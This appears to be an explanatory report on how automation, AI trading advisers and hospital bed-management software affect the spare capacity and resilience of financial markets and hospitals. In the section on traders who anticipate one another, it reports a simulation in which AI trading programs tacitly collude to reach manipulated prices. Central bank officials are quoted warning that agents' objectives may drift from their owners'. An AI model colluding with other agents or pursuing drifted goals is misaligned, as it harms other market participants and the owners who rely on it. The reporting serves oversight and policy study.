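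### Why varying the rules worked and varying the models didn't

Kohli then tried several remedies on the same simulated prices and clients. The first column of figures shows the change in tail liquidation, and the second shows the change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk and trading costs.

| Remedy | Tail liquidation | Clients' yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | about 0% | +0.03 points |
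| Much more personal advice | +6% | +0.41 points |
| Strong random noise in each adviser's views | +12% | −2.26 points |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% | −0.02 points |
| A limit on the advisers' share of trading | −35% | 0.00 points |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 points |

An adviser that favors one company usually buys its shares and sells another's, so when millions of advisers agree, they crowd into the same shares but sell little of the market as a whole. A volatility target makes clients sell across all their holdings at once when volatility rises. Kohli's advisers all measured volatility with the same formula, so two clients with different AI models and different opinions still sold on the same day. Having ten providers instead of one dominant provider did not prevent this.

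More personal advice made market-wide falls slightly worse. When the advisers crowd into some shares, their buying partly absorbs the forced sales. More personal advice makes clients' purchases and sales cancel out beforehand, which leaves less buying to absorb the forced sales. Random noise mainly made the advisers trade far more, which was expensive for clients.

The best remedy also depends on the risk rule. When every client had a volatility target, using different settings cut tail liquidation by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19%. When every client had a drawdown rule, slower trading cut tail liquidation by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Clients' losses already reached the 15% trigger at different times because their portfolios differed, so the main problem was the size of each sale.

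The limit on trading took effect only when the advisers' combined orders passed 20% of a day's normal volume, and then held them to 10%. It restricted trading on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with varied settings and slower trading. In combination, the limit served as a reserve, and the other two measures handled ordinary variation.

Having several providers did limit the damage when one model failed, as having several suppliers does for a warehouse, but it didn't protect against a shock that reached all of them. Kohli gave all the clients of one provider a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, regardless of how many providers there were.

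### How much the simulation can support

The result on diversification follows largely from the assumption in Kohli's model that the advisers' opinions are mostly about which stocks to prefer. If one dominant AI adviser led all its users to sell stocks and hold cash, its market share would matter a great deal, as the test with false information shows. Nobody yet knows whether real AI advisers more often share opinions about which stocks to prefer or about whether to hold stocks at all.

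The risk rules are assumptions too. Kohli borrowed them from existing investment strategies and could not observe how many AI advisers use them, because AI advice on this scale doesn't exist yet. The simulated advisers are programs with fixed rules rather than language models. The simulated market contains no bonds or shares in small companies, whose prices usually move more when someone sells. It also has no investors who buy when they see forced selling, which could make the falls smaller.

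The estimated levels of tail liquidation are rough, since Kohli reports 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another for what appear to be the same settings. The comparison between remedies is more reliable, because both versions of the market had the same underlying prices and clients. The combined remedy cut tail liquidation by 59–70% under 14 sets of assumptions. In a further test, where buyers retreated much more in a crisis, one of three simulated markets collapsed without the remedy and none did with it. The benefit to clients was less reliable and sometimes negative, so it's safer to conclude that the remedy did them little harm.

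Kohli also proposes a warning measure that combines the size of the advisers' total daily trades with market volatility and the effect of sales on prices. Kohli simulated 240 markets with varied settings. In those held back for testing, the measure explained 56% of the variation in later tail liquidation, while the concentration of model providers explained none. All the markets followed Kohli's own equations, though, so regulators would need data from real advisers before relying on the measure.

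### Traders who anticipate one another

Kohli's advisers react to prices but don't try to guess what other advisers will do. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) uses game theory to study traders who do try. Suppose an investor can sell a share now for $98. It will be worth $100 if most other investors hold theirs, but only $80 if most of them sell first. Holding is better on average only if the chance of a rush to sell is below 10%. Every other investor faces the same choice, so a rumour that raises investors' estimate of that chance from 9% to 11% can start the rush without any bad news about the company.

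Selling becomes more attractive as more people sell, which economists call a strategic complementarity. According to Kohli's summary, Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that common data, speed and these complementarities make AI-driven crises faster and more severe. In the example, investors with the same data pass the 10% mark at the same moment, and their software sells too fast for a calmer buyer to step in. The same logic can also prevent a crisis. If the chance of a rush is really 3%, and AI traders estimate it more accurately than frightened people do, they will all hold. The theory explains how a market could tip either way, but not how likely each outcome is.

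Kohli's remedies might be less effective against this kind of selling. A fund told to sell over five days would finish last if others sold in five minutes, so it would want to start selling earlier or break the rule. Slower selling is much easier to sustain if regulators or trading platforms require it of everyone.

AI traders might also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Wharton business school simulation in which AI programs traded with one another. Without communicating, the programs could gradually arrive at manipulated prices by responding repeatedly to each other's trades. Their behaviour would be correlated without causing a crash, and in calm markets it could look like stability. But if the programs earned more by trading less with outsiders, the market would be weaker, because fewer firms would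 compete to buy when somebody had to sell.

### What central banks are worried about

Central banks have become more concerned as AI systems have begun to act by themselves. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether firms' use of AI models could harm financial stability. The committee watches for risks to the whole financial system. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets but would keep watching for herding (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

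In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, makes a similar argument about agents that respond alike to the same triggers. Breeden adds that an agent's objectives might drift from those its owner set. For these reasons, Breeden wants regulators to check not only whether each firm uses its models properly but also whether the whole system can observe and contain what the agents do together. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. If Kohli is right, those simulations should vary the agents' risk limits as well as their language models.

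Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react alike to news, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt the market, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also warned that bank customers' AI agents might detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically.

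A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only part in cash or assets it can sell quickly. Suppose this reserve equals 20% of deposits. The bank has five days to find more money if customers withdraw 4% a day, but only five hours if their AI agents withdraw 4% an hour. Runs are already fast without AI agents. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day. Agents could make runs this fast more common. They could also move money out of sound banks to get a slightly better interest rate, which would make every bank's deposits less dependable.

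Officials are concerned about more than trading by AI. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of the market contacts who answered named AI as a major risk to the financial system. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, also warned about financing the same week. If investors lose confidence in AI companies, funds that own a lot of their shares or debt may face withdrawals and have to sell, which would start a selling loop even if no AI were trading.

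This kind of correlated behaviour is common among hedge funds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes funds borrowing to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. When some of them cut their positions in 2026, they seem to have contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Other markets were largely unaffected, and British government bonds traded normally. A selling loop can therefore stay local if investors elsewhere are still able to buy.

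### Circuit breakers and kill switches

After the 1987 crash, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices fall too far. Trading across the US stock market now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The pause gives investors time to find cash, check whether a price makes sense and decide to buy. In the flash crash, a pause of only five seconds in trading the index contracts was enough for prices to stop falling, because the main problem was speed, not a lack of willing buyers.

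The US market-wide circuit breaker, which first pauses trading when the market falls 7% in a day, did so four times in March 2020. It can stop a one-day collapse, but not smaller falls that add up over several days. Kohli's simulated market had the same 7% rule. The rule did not trigger until a harsher version of the simulation, in which every client had an automatic risk rule and the price impact of sales grew in proportion to their size. Even then, it triggered on only 0.32% of days. Kohli concludes that market-wide breakers are necessary but act late.

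A circuit breaker can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. The two limits were so close together that many investors apparently rushed to sell after the first pause for fear of being locked in.

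Breeden suggests similar protection for AI, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models cause a meltdown. In September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). But if the cautious fund from the earlier example also trades through AI software, a switch that stops all AI trading would block its purchase of up to $82 of shares along with the forced sales. It would also leave trading to humans, and firms may no longer have enough staff to handle it. These risks are much smaller if the switch stops only one firm's faulty program, such as the one that ruined the US broker Knight Capital in 2012.

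Kohli's limit on advisers' trading is milder than closing the market, since it only slows the shared selling. It requires someone to know how much all the advisers are trading in total, which no single company knows. Kohli suggests that companies add up their clients' trades in encrypted form, with a little random noise, so that a regulator sees only the total. In the simulation, with ten million clients, this worked as well as exact data. With only 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days.

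### The case that automation makes markets stronger

Automated trading has probably made ordinary trading cheaper and prices more accurate. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange gradually automated its published price quotes, starting with a few shares. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this gradual change to separate the effect of algorithms from other trends. It found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, mainly for large companies, and that quotes reflected new information better. Better AI could extend these gains to more markets. A trading system that values shares accurately may also buy those that a forced sale has made too cheap.

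Hendershott and colleagues studied a calm period and left open whether algorithms help as much in a turbulent or falling market. The flash crash came a year before their paper appeared. A narrow gap between buying and selling prices shows that small trades are cheap, but it is weak evidence of how much anyone would buy in a panic.

Firms also use autonomous AI for trading less than the warnings might suggest. According to Breeden, trading firms mostly use it for lower-risk work such as research, and Barr said that generative AI wasn't yet widely used for autonomous trading. In the regulators' survey, few British firms expected to let agents execute trades soon. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions by itself.

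These accounts are good evidence that AI agents aren't driving markets today. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism in Kohli's simulation, which needs only a shared risk rule and software that acts on it quickly. Investors already manage up to $2 trillion with strategies that respond to volatility, and many of these strategies sell automatically when it rises. Even if a bank keeps a person in charge of every AI trade, many other investors' formulas can still sell on the same day.

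## What happens when software fills hospital beds more tightly?

A hospital can count its empty beds every morning, whereas nobody knows in advance how much buyers would spend in a falling market. Each empty bed costs money, and someone on a waiting list could be using it, so managers have good reasons to fill it. Bed-management software helps by shortening the time each patient spends in a bed and the time the bed stands empty between patients. The hospital can keep the freed capacity as a reserve for a bad week or use it to admit more patients.

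### From a forecast to a bed

The software first forecasts how many patients will need a bed and how many beds will come free. To forecast admissions, it can add up each emergency patient's probability of being admitted, as King and colleagues' model does. Predicting when beds will come free is harder. Patients leave because they recover or die, and *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* notes that a model has to recognise both recovery and decline. Many of the models reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Demand and Capacity Modelling of Healthcare Systems* (Ribeiro, Fan and colleagues) only sort patients into short and long stays. Another, which predicted children's stays in days, was off by 3.5 days on average. *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* (Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the total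 number of discharges instead. With that number, managers could send patients with simpler needs to a neighbouring hospital before the emergency department fills up.

Forecasting software can improve bed planning at one hospital site but not at another. *Development of a machine learning model* describes a test on new patients at three sites of a large NHS trust, where software predicted how many intensive-care beds planned surgery would need the next day. At two sites, the better of two models made about one fewer wrong prediction every three days than the existing planning system. At the third, the existing system was more accurate.

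The software then matches patients to beds. NHS AI Lab's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes a prototype for this, built during a 14-week project at Kettering General Hospital in England. The project compared two methods. Greedy allocation gives each patient the best bed available at that moment. Monte Carlo tree search simulates who might arrive over the next couple of hours and takes those possible arrivals into account when choosing a bed.

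Suppose a ward has one single room and one bed in a shared bay. A patient with a broken hip could use either, and greedy allocation gives them the single room because it is quieter. An hour later a patient with flu arrives and needs isolation, so staff have to move the first patient. Tree search can account for the benefit of leaving a bed empty, which greedy allocation can't, so it would have kept the single room free if an infectious patient had been likely enough to arrive. The Kettering team put greedy allocation in the prototype because it needed less computing power and staff could follow its reasons. The screen showed forecast demand, so staff could hold a bed back themselves. But they had little ability to see the effect of a new ward layout or a flu peak, when holding beds back would matter most.

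In a command centre, hospital staff act on these forecasts and suggestions. *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) describes the one at Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England. Up to 30 staff from different departments sit together facing eight large screens, which show near-live data and alerts about delays and risks to patients. Some alerts follow simple rules and others come from machine learning. People still make the decisions, with a senior clinician or manager on hand.

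### Going solid

Long before hospitals had AI command centres, Cook and Rasmussen warned in *Going solid* (2005) about what happens when every bed is full. The title is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it also holds steam, which compresses and absorbs changes in pressure. Without steam, it suddenly becomes hard to control.

Hospital units are usually loosely coupled. If intensive care is full, a new patient can wait in the recovery room or the emergency department. Once those are full too, a small event in one unit can stop work in another. Cook and Rasmussen describe a case from a large American hospital:

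- Patient A's operation was nearly over, but the recovery room had no space.
- Patient B was taking up space in the recovery room because intensive care was full.
- Patient C was well enough to leave intensive care, but the ordinary ward was full.
- Patient D was ready to leave the ward, but was waiting for a relative to drive him home.

A late lift therefore held up an operating room. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each expected discharge to the expected end of an operation, and senior managers helped make decisions about individual beds. In another case, staff cancelled an operation after anaesthetising the patient, because the intensive-care bed they were counting on didn't come free.

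Cook and Rasmussen explain how hospitals get into this position using Rasmussen's model of safety. The model represents an organisation's current way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries. If it crosses the economic boundary, the hospital runs out of money. If it crosses the workload boundary, staff have more work than they can do. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, accidents happen. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to avoid overwork, and both pressures move the hospital towards accidents.

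Nobody knows where the accident boundary is until an accident happens, so organisations set a margin short of it. Over time, the margin tends to drift towards the boundary. A hospital may have a rule that surgeons start a major operation only when an intensive-care bed is empty. One busy day, a surgeon starts without an empty bed because one should be free by noon, and the bed is free in time. After a few months without harm, this has become normal practice, and the hospital has less protection than its written rule suggests. A painful, well-publicised accident usually pulls the margin back. Going solid makes the drift more dangerous because small events now move the hospital a long way, and it has little distance left before the boundary.

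Cook and Rasmussen partly blame information systems. Together with modern management methods, these systems let hospitals find and remove inefficiency, some of which had been absorbing surges. Computers also link units that used to run independently. Cook and Rasmussen expected technology to make some work safer, but thought hospitals might use up the gain by letting the margin drift further. They cite Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", under which people respond to every improvement by running the system harder until it is at capacity again.

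Staff respond by hiding beds. They may report that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or exaggerate how ill their patients are to get more nurses. A doctor may keep a patient in intensive care who is well enough for the ward, and move them only when a surgical patient is ready to take the bed. Like the unrecorded cartons in a warehouse, a hidden bed is a buffer that nobody else can use. Hiding beds therefore helps one unit but prolongs the shortage everywhere else. It also leaves managers and clinicians with different ideas of how close the hospital is to trouble.

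Cook and Rasmussen support this account with cases and a model. They don't measure how much information systems reduced slack, and they say that little research existed on the subject. In the four-patient case, the hospital created a central post to manage beds partly because it was already full, so the case isn't evidence that central control caused the shortage.

### What the Bradford evaluation found

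Johnson and colleagues studied some of this by comparing Bradford Royal Infirmary with Huddersfield Royal Infirmary, 15 miles away, which had no plans for a command centre when the study began. They used patient records from January 2018 to August 2021, observed Bradford's command centre for 72 hours, and interviewed 15 staff in Bradford and four in Huddersfield.

*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) reports the safety results. The table shows weekly averages as a percentage of emergency admissions. The comparison figures cover the whole Calderdale and Huddersfield hospital group.

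| Period | Deaths, Bradford | Deaths, comparison | Readmitted within 72 hours, Bradford | Readmitted within 72 hours, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2018, before any changes | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| July 2018–April 2019, programme to speed patient flow | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| May–November 2019, screens introduced | 1.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| December 2019–April 2021, centre active | 1.7% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
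| May–August 2021, staff training resumed | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

Deaths rose and fell together at both sites. Readmissions in Bradford fell with the earlier programme to speed patient flow, before the screens arrived. When Mebrahtu and colleagues counted that programme as part of the change, mortality fell significantly in Bradford, but it also fell at the comparison hospitals. When they counted only the screens and the centre, they found no significant change in any safety measure. Johnson and colleagues also found no significant difference in the quantitative outcomes and no conclusive effect on patient flow.

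Staff were much more positive. They had more confidence that the hospital was under control, and many felt the centre had been invaluable during the pandemic, when it added a COVID-19 display. They gave more credit to the new ways of working than to the technology. But some front-line staff felt watched and feared unwelcome interventions from the centre. The centre also found problems that wards regarded as their own business. Its displays sometimes differed from what ward staff reported, so people had to check several sources. Cook and Rasmussen thought this kind of disagreement between centre and ward would accompany the hiding of beds, though Johnson and colleagues don't describe anyone hiding them.

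The study can't show that the centre had no effect. It had been fully active for only about three months when the pandemic reached British hospitals and changed almost everything the researchers were measuring. Huddersfield staff then visited Bradford and copied parts of the centre for their own pandemic response. If the approach works, copying it would have improved Huddersfield's results too, making the difference between the hospitals smaller. The pandemic was a severe test of resilience, but the study couldn't separate the centre's part in Bradford's response from everything else staff did.

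The hospital's own figures look better. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026) cites a case study that credits the centre with 90% fewer patients in the wrong bed and a rise in early discharges from 35% to 54%. Those improvements may be real, but without a comparison hospital, the earlier patient-flow programme could also explain them.

### Do fuller hospitals harm patients?

If software raises occupancy, the effect on patients depends on how dangerous a full hospital is. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2015) provides the best-known estimate. It covered 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions in 83 German hospitals and found that deaths rose sharply above 92.5% occupancy (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2014). About 17% of patients were in hospitals above that level during their first week. High occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths among them, according to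 *The Tipping Point* in Becker's Hospital Review. Kuntz and colleagues argue that a hospital reaches this point when it has used up its buffers and its managers have no emergency measures left. Staff then have to ration care, and they make more mistakes under stress.

Other studies find smaller effects. Madsen, Ladelund and Linneberg (2014), in *High levels of bed occupancy*, analysed all 2.65 million admissions to Danish medical departments from 1995 to 2012. Mortality was 9% higher at high occupancy than at low occupancy. In England, Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani (2022), in *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality*, found that hospitals with occupancy five percentage points higher had 1.1% more deaths overall and 3.1% more deaths after surgery. They found no clear link with deaths from heart attack, stroke or hip fracture, perhaps because full hospitals put the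 most urgent patients first. (They translate the 1.1% into 685 extra inpatient deaths a year at an average hospital, but that number is 1.1% of admissions. It should be 1.1% of deaths, which is far fewer.)

The English result may reflect poor management more than full beds. Hospitals that were always fuller had higher overall mortality, but when a hospital became fuller than usual, its overall mortality didn't rise. Poor management could cause both long stays, which fill beds, and worse care. Deaths after surgery did rise when the same hospital became fuller, which is better evidence that occupancy itself does harm.

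Staffing is another possible explanation. In *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality*, occupancy predicted deaths in English hospitals only about a third as strongly as the number of doctors per bed. Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, had no staffing data, but they adjusted for how a full day changes the next day's admissions and discharges, which affect both occupancy and deaths. Most studies ignore this. From 1.15 million stays at 102 Swiss hospitals, they estimated that each unusually full day raised a patient's odds of dying within 14 days by 2%. They set the cut-off for "unusually full" separately for each hospital, and it ranged from 42% of the busiest day's patients at one small hospital to 96% at a university hospital.

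*Lowering levels of bed occupancy is associated with decreased inhospital mortality* (2015) describes how a large English hospital cut average medical occupancy from 93.7% to 90.2%, after which its mortality measures fell by 4.5–4.8%. That is about six times the effect per percentage point that Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani found, so other changes at the hospital probably helped. In an editorial summarised by Medical Xpress (2015), Goodacre and Campbell suggested that doctors may also have admitted patients who were less ill because more beds were free. The mortality figures didn't adjust for severity.

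*Association between hospital bed occupancy and outcomes in emergency care* largely avoids this problem because it followed everyone who came to six emergency departments in Stockholm, whether or not they were admitted. It found no significant link between occupancy and death within 30 days. Its estimate for the fullest hospitals ranged from 4% fewer deaths to 27% more, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as Denmark's. It also found that a 10% rise in occupancy added 16 minutes to the average emergency visit and cut the share of patients admitted by 1.9 percentage points. If doctors in full hospitals send the less ill patients home, the patients who remain are sicker on average, and a study of inpatients alone could mistake this for harm from crowding.

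Crowding can also lead to more deaths outside the hospital. *The Association Between Hospital Occupancy and Mortality Among Medicare Patients* examined older Americans with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. Higher occupancy on the day a patient left was associated with 38% lower odds of dying in hospital, but 28% higher odds of dying elsewhere within 30 days. Full hospitals may have been discharging some patients too early, so a bed manager who looked only at inpatient deaths could wrongly conclude that crowding helped.

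There is also evidence, though weaker, that fuller hospitals have more infections. *Private patient rooms and hospital-acquired methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* found that in US hospitals, each extra percentage point of occupancy went with 0.7–1.6% more infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. *Healthcare-associated infections and antimicrobial use in acute care hospitals in Greece, 2022* found that ten extra points of occupancy went with about one more infected patient in every hundred. Infections may also raise occupancy, because infected patients stay longer. The World Health Organization's *Core components for effective infection prevention and control programmes* strongly recommends that hospitals never exceed their standard capacity, but the 19 studies behind this and its staffing advice are of very low quality by its own rating.

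Extreme crowding seems clearly dangerous. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* found that, among intensive-care patients with COVID-19, the risk of death rose by 31% for every 100% by which a unit exceeded its pre-pandemic capacity. Very high occupancy did more harm in larger units. This fits the queueing result that large units run well with proportionally less spare capacity, which leaves them less room for a lasting surge.

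### The 85% rule

Many managers have a simpler guide, which is to keep average occupancy at or below 85%. The usual source is a 1999 computer simulation by Bagust and colleagues of emergency admissions to one imaginary English hospital. *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy* (Bain, Taylor and colleagues, 2010) quotes its conclusion that risks became noticeable above about 85%, and that at 90% or more a hospital could expect regular shortages and occasional crises. By 2004 an Australasian medical college was presenting 85% as a law of queueing theory that applied even to banks and ticket booths.

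Bain and colleagues object that no queueing theorist would accept 85% as a safe occupancy for every hospital. Occupancy and the chance of finding no bed both depend on how patients arrive, how long they stay and how many beds there are, so 85% can be safe in one hospital but not in another. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* explains that Bagust's simulation had a pool of 200 beds. A standard formula gives similar results for a pool of that size, with the hospital turning away about one patient in 1,000 at 83% occupancy, one in 100 at 90% and three in 100 at 93%.

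Smaller units need to keep a far larger share of their beds free. The Strategy Unit (2024), an NHS analysis team, gives the example of a children's unit in Greater Manchester with 34 beds and an average occupancy of 54%. An arriving child had only a 0.1% chance of finding every bed full. If managers cut the unit to 22 beds to reach 85% occupancy, that chance would rise to 34%.

Pratt and Wood (2021), in *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, simulated wards using lengths of stay from across England. The right average occupancy was 45–79% for a ward with 15 beds and 64–84% for one with 50. It also depended on the type of patient and on how often managers would accept running out of beds. For almost all the wards they considered, 85% was too high, so a program that applied it to every ward would repeat the target's mistake. Critics of the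 85% target therefore give little support to managers who want to run their wards fuller, but they do support careful use of software. Bain and colleagues argue that tools which monitor demand and forecast shortages remove the need for a single number.

### Reserve or extra admissions

Little's law, applied to beds, shows the choice that managers face when software shortens stays:

occupancy = average stay × patients discharged per day / beds

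A hospital with 100 beds, an average stay of three days and 30 discharges a day is 90% full. If software cuts the average stay by a tenth, to 2.7 days, and discharges stay at 30 a day, occupancy drops to 81% and the hospital has nine more empty beds. The hospital could instead raise discharges to about 33 a day and stay 90% full. Both are improvements, but only the first leaves more beds in reserve.

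Varghese reviews results from AI command centres, which were fully operational in 68 of 6,093 US hospitals. The hospitals reported these results themselves, and Varghese warns against treating them as proof of cause and effect. Several of the centres opened years before the review.

| Hospital or group | Reported gain | What happened to the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, US | Emergency patients assigned a bed 3.5 hours sooner | Occupancy rose from 85% to 92% |
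| Deaconess, US | Added capacity without new buildings | 2,000 more patients a year |
| Humber River, Canada | The equivalent of 35 more beds | Emergency visits rose 8% while waits fell 23%, so growth probably took part of it |
| Tampa General, US | 30 beds freed by shorter stays | Not reported |
| AdventHealth, US | 11 hospitals managed from one centre | 2,500 patients moved to sites with free ventilators and beds during the pandemic |

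Johns Hopkins and Deaconess used at least part of the gain in efficiency to treat more people, as Hirschhorn's law would predict. This isn't necessarily a bad choice, because patients who would have waited or gone elsewhere got treatment. But it makes the gain poor evidence that the hospitals became more resilient. At Johns Hopkins, the share of empty beds fell by almost half.

Even that doesn't settle whether Johns Hopkins became more fragile, because an empty bed isn't always ready for a patient. A hospital might have 100 beds, of which 85 are occupied, ten are waiting for cleaning or paperwork and five are ready. If software cuts the ten to three and the hospital admits seven more patients, occupancy rises to 92%. Five beds are still ready, so the hospital copes with an ordinary busy hour as well as before. But in a major emergency, staff could previously have readied the ten waiting beds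 within a few hours and taken 15 extra patients. Now they can take only eight. To judge such a change, managers need to know how many beds are ready, how many could be ready within hours and how many have nurses.

The newer forecasting studies can't answer the question either. The test of intensive-care forecasts measured their accuracy but not what the trust did with any beds it saved. Acosta-Perez and colleagues' forecasts are meant to relieve crowded emergency departments, but whether this leaves beds in reserve depends on whether managers fill them with planned admissions.

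AdventHealth has the best claim to improved resilience. Transfers between its hospitals rose by more than 600% during the pandemic, so a free bed at one site could serve patients from another. A shared reserve of beds gave the same benefit in Cheng and colleagues' simulation. This benefit depends on some hospital in the group having space. A centre that filled every site to 95% in normal times would have had far fewer places to send patients.

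Hospitals can also add buffers that don't use ward beds. *Systemic solutions to emergency department boarding* reports that 45% of 224 groups of American hospital doctors in a 2025 survey used a discharge lounge, where patients who are ready to leave can wait. Patient D could have waited for his ride in one without delaying the operating room.

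## How large should buffers be, and how can an optimiser be made to keep them?

A hospital manager who wants to keep five beds empty has to write that into the software that assigns beds, or the software will eventually fill them. The same is true of reserve stock in a warehouse. Operations researchers have four main ways to do this, and each requires managers to know something different about the shocks they are preparing for.

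### Four ways to write a reserve into an optimiser

| Method | What the optimiser does | What managers have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hard minimum | Minimises average cost, subject to reserve ≥ R | The right size of the reserve, R |
| Shortage penalty | Minimises the average of (running cost + penalty × missing units) | The harm from a missing unit and the chance of a shock |
| Conditional value at risk | Minimises the average cost of the worst days, such as the worst 1% | The chance and size of rare losses |
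| Robust optimisation | Minimises the highest cost in any scenario on a list | Which scenarios are possible |
| Distributionally robust optimisation, a variant | Minimises the highest average cost under any probabilities in a set | A range for the probabilities |

The warehouse discussed earlier pays 1 a day for each reserve unit. A shock takes away 20 units, and the warehouse loses 200 for each one it cannot replace from its reserve. If the chance of a shock is 0.2% a day, the average cost is 8 a day with no reserve and 20 a day with 20 reserve units, so an optimiser that minimises average cost keeps no reserve.

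With a hard minimum of 20 units, the program keeps the reserve whatever it estimates about shocks. The extra 12 a day works like an insurance premium. But managers have to choose the minimum, and they can easily set it too high. *A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control under service-level type constraints* (2026) reports that as researchers raised the service level an ordering program had to meet, the return on stock fell only a little at first, then more and more steeply. The rule also has to state when staff may use the reserve, because a program that must hold 20 units at the end of every day, including the day of the shock, can't ship any of them.

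The program will keep the reserve only if the shortage penalty exceeds the daily cost of holding a unit divided by the chance of a shock. With a 0.2% chance, that is 1 / 0.002 = 500, so managers would have to raise the penalty from 200 to more than 500. The program would then apply the higher penalty to ordinary shortages too. For example, the retailer that loses $4 on a missed sale and $1 on an unsold unit stocks enough to meet all demand 80% of the time. If managers multiply the $4 by two and a half as a precaution against disruptions, the program will stock enough for 91% of the time. The retailer will then hold more of every product but still have very little protection against a supplier that closes for ten days.

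Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst days, here the worst 1%. Without a reserve, a fifth of those days are shocks that cost 4,000 each and the rest cost nothing, so CVaR is 800. With the full reserve of 20 units, every day costs 20, so CVaR is also 20. Each unit adds 1 to the cost of every day but takes 40 off the average of the worst days, so an optimiser that minimises CVaR keeps all 20.

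Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate CVaR without first working out which days are the worst:

CVaR = the lowest value, over all a, of [a + average of max(cost − a, 0) / s]

Here s is the share of days that count as worst, and a is a threshold cost. Without a reserve, the best threshold is 0, and the formula gives 8 / 0.01 = 800. The optimiser can search for the threshold and the plan at the same time, using only a list of sample days. The problem often reduces to a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many variables. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that costs vary smoothly, whereas the warehouse's cost jumps from 0 to 4,000. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* explains that CVaR handles such jumps by splitting the probability. In the example, it counts just enough ordinary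 days to fill the worst 1%.

An optimiser that minimised an older measure, value at risk, would remove the reserve. Value at risk is the cost that a plan exceeds on no more than 1% of days, which is 0 without a reserve and 20 with one. It does not reflect how high costs are on the remaining days. In the supply-chain simulations of *MORSE* (2025), a few extreme outcomes hardly changed value at risk but shifted CVaR considerably.

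CVaR alone can be far too cautious. In the warehouse, it would justify the whole reserve for a shock that came only once in 50 years. *Securing the Flow* (2026), a model for sizing energy stores against the closure of shipping chokepoints, therefore mixes the two goals:

score = (1 − λ) × average cost + λ × CVaR

With λ at 10%, the warehouse keeps its reserve if shocks come more often than about once every six years. Managers who don't know what λ should be can decide how rare a shock they want to cover and calculate λ from that.

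They also have to decide what counts as a loss, because a risk-averse objective that measures only profit can shrink a buffer. Suppose a shop earns $4 on each unit it sells, loses $1 on each one left over, and expects demand of either 50 or 150 units, both equally likely. If it orders 150, it earns $600 or $100. If it orders 50, it always earns $200. The larger order earns more on average, but a program that maximises profit in the worse half of cases orders 50, and when demand is 150, 100 customers leave with nothing.

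### When nobody knows the chance of a shock

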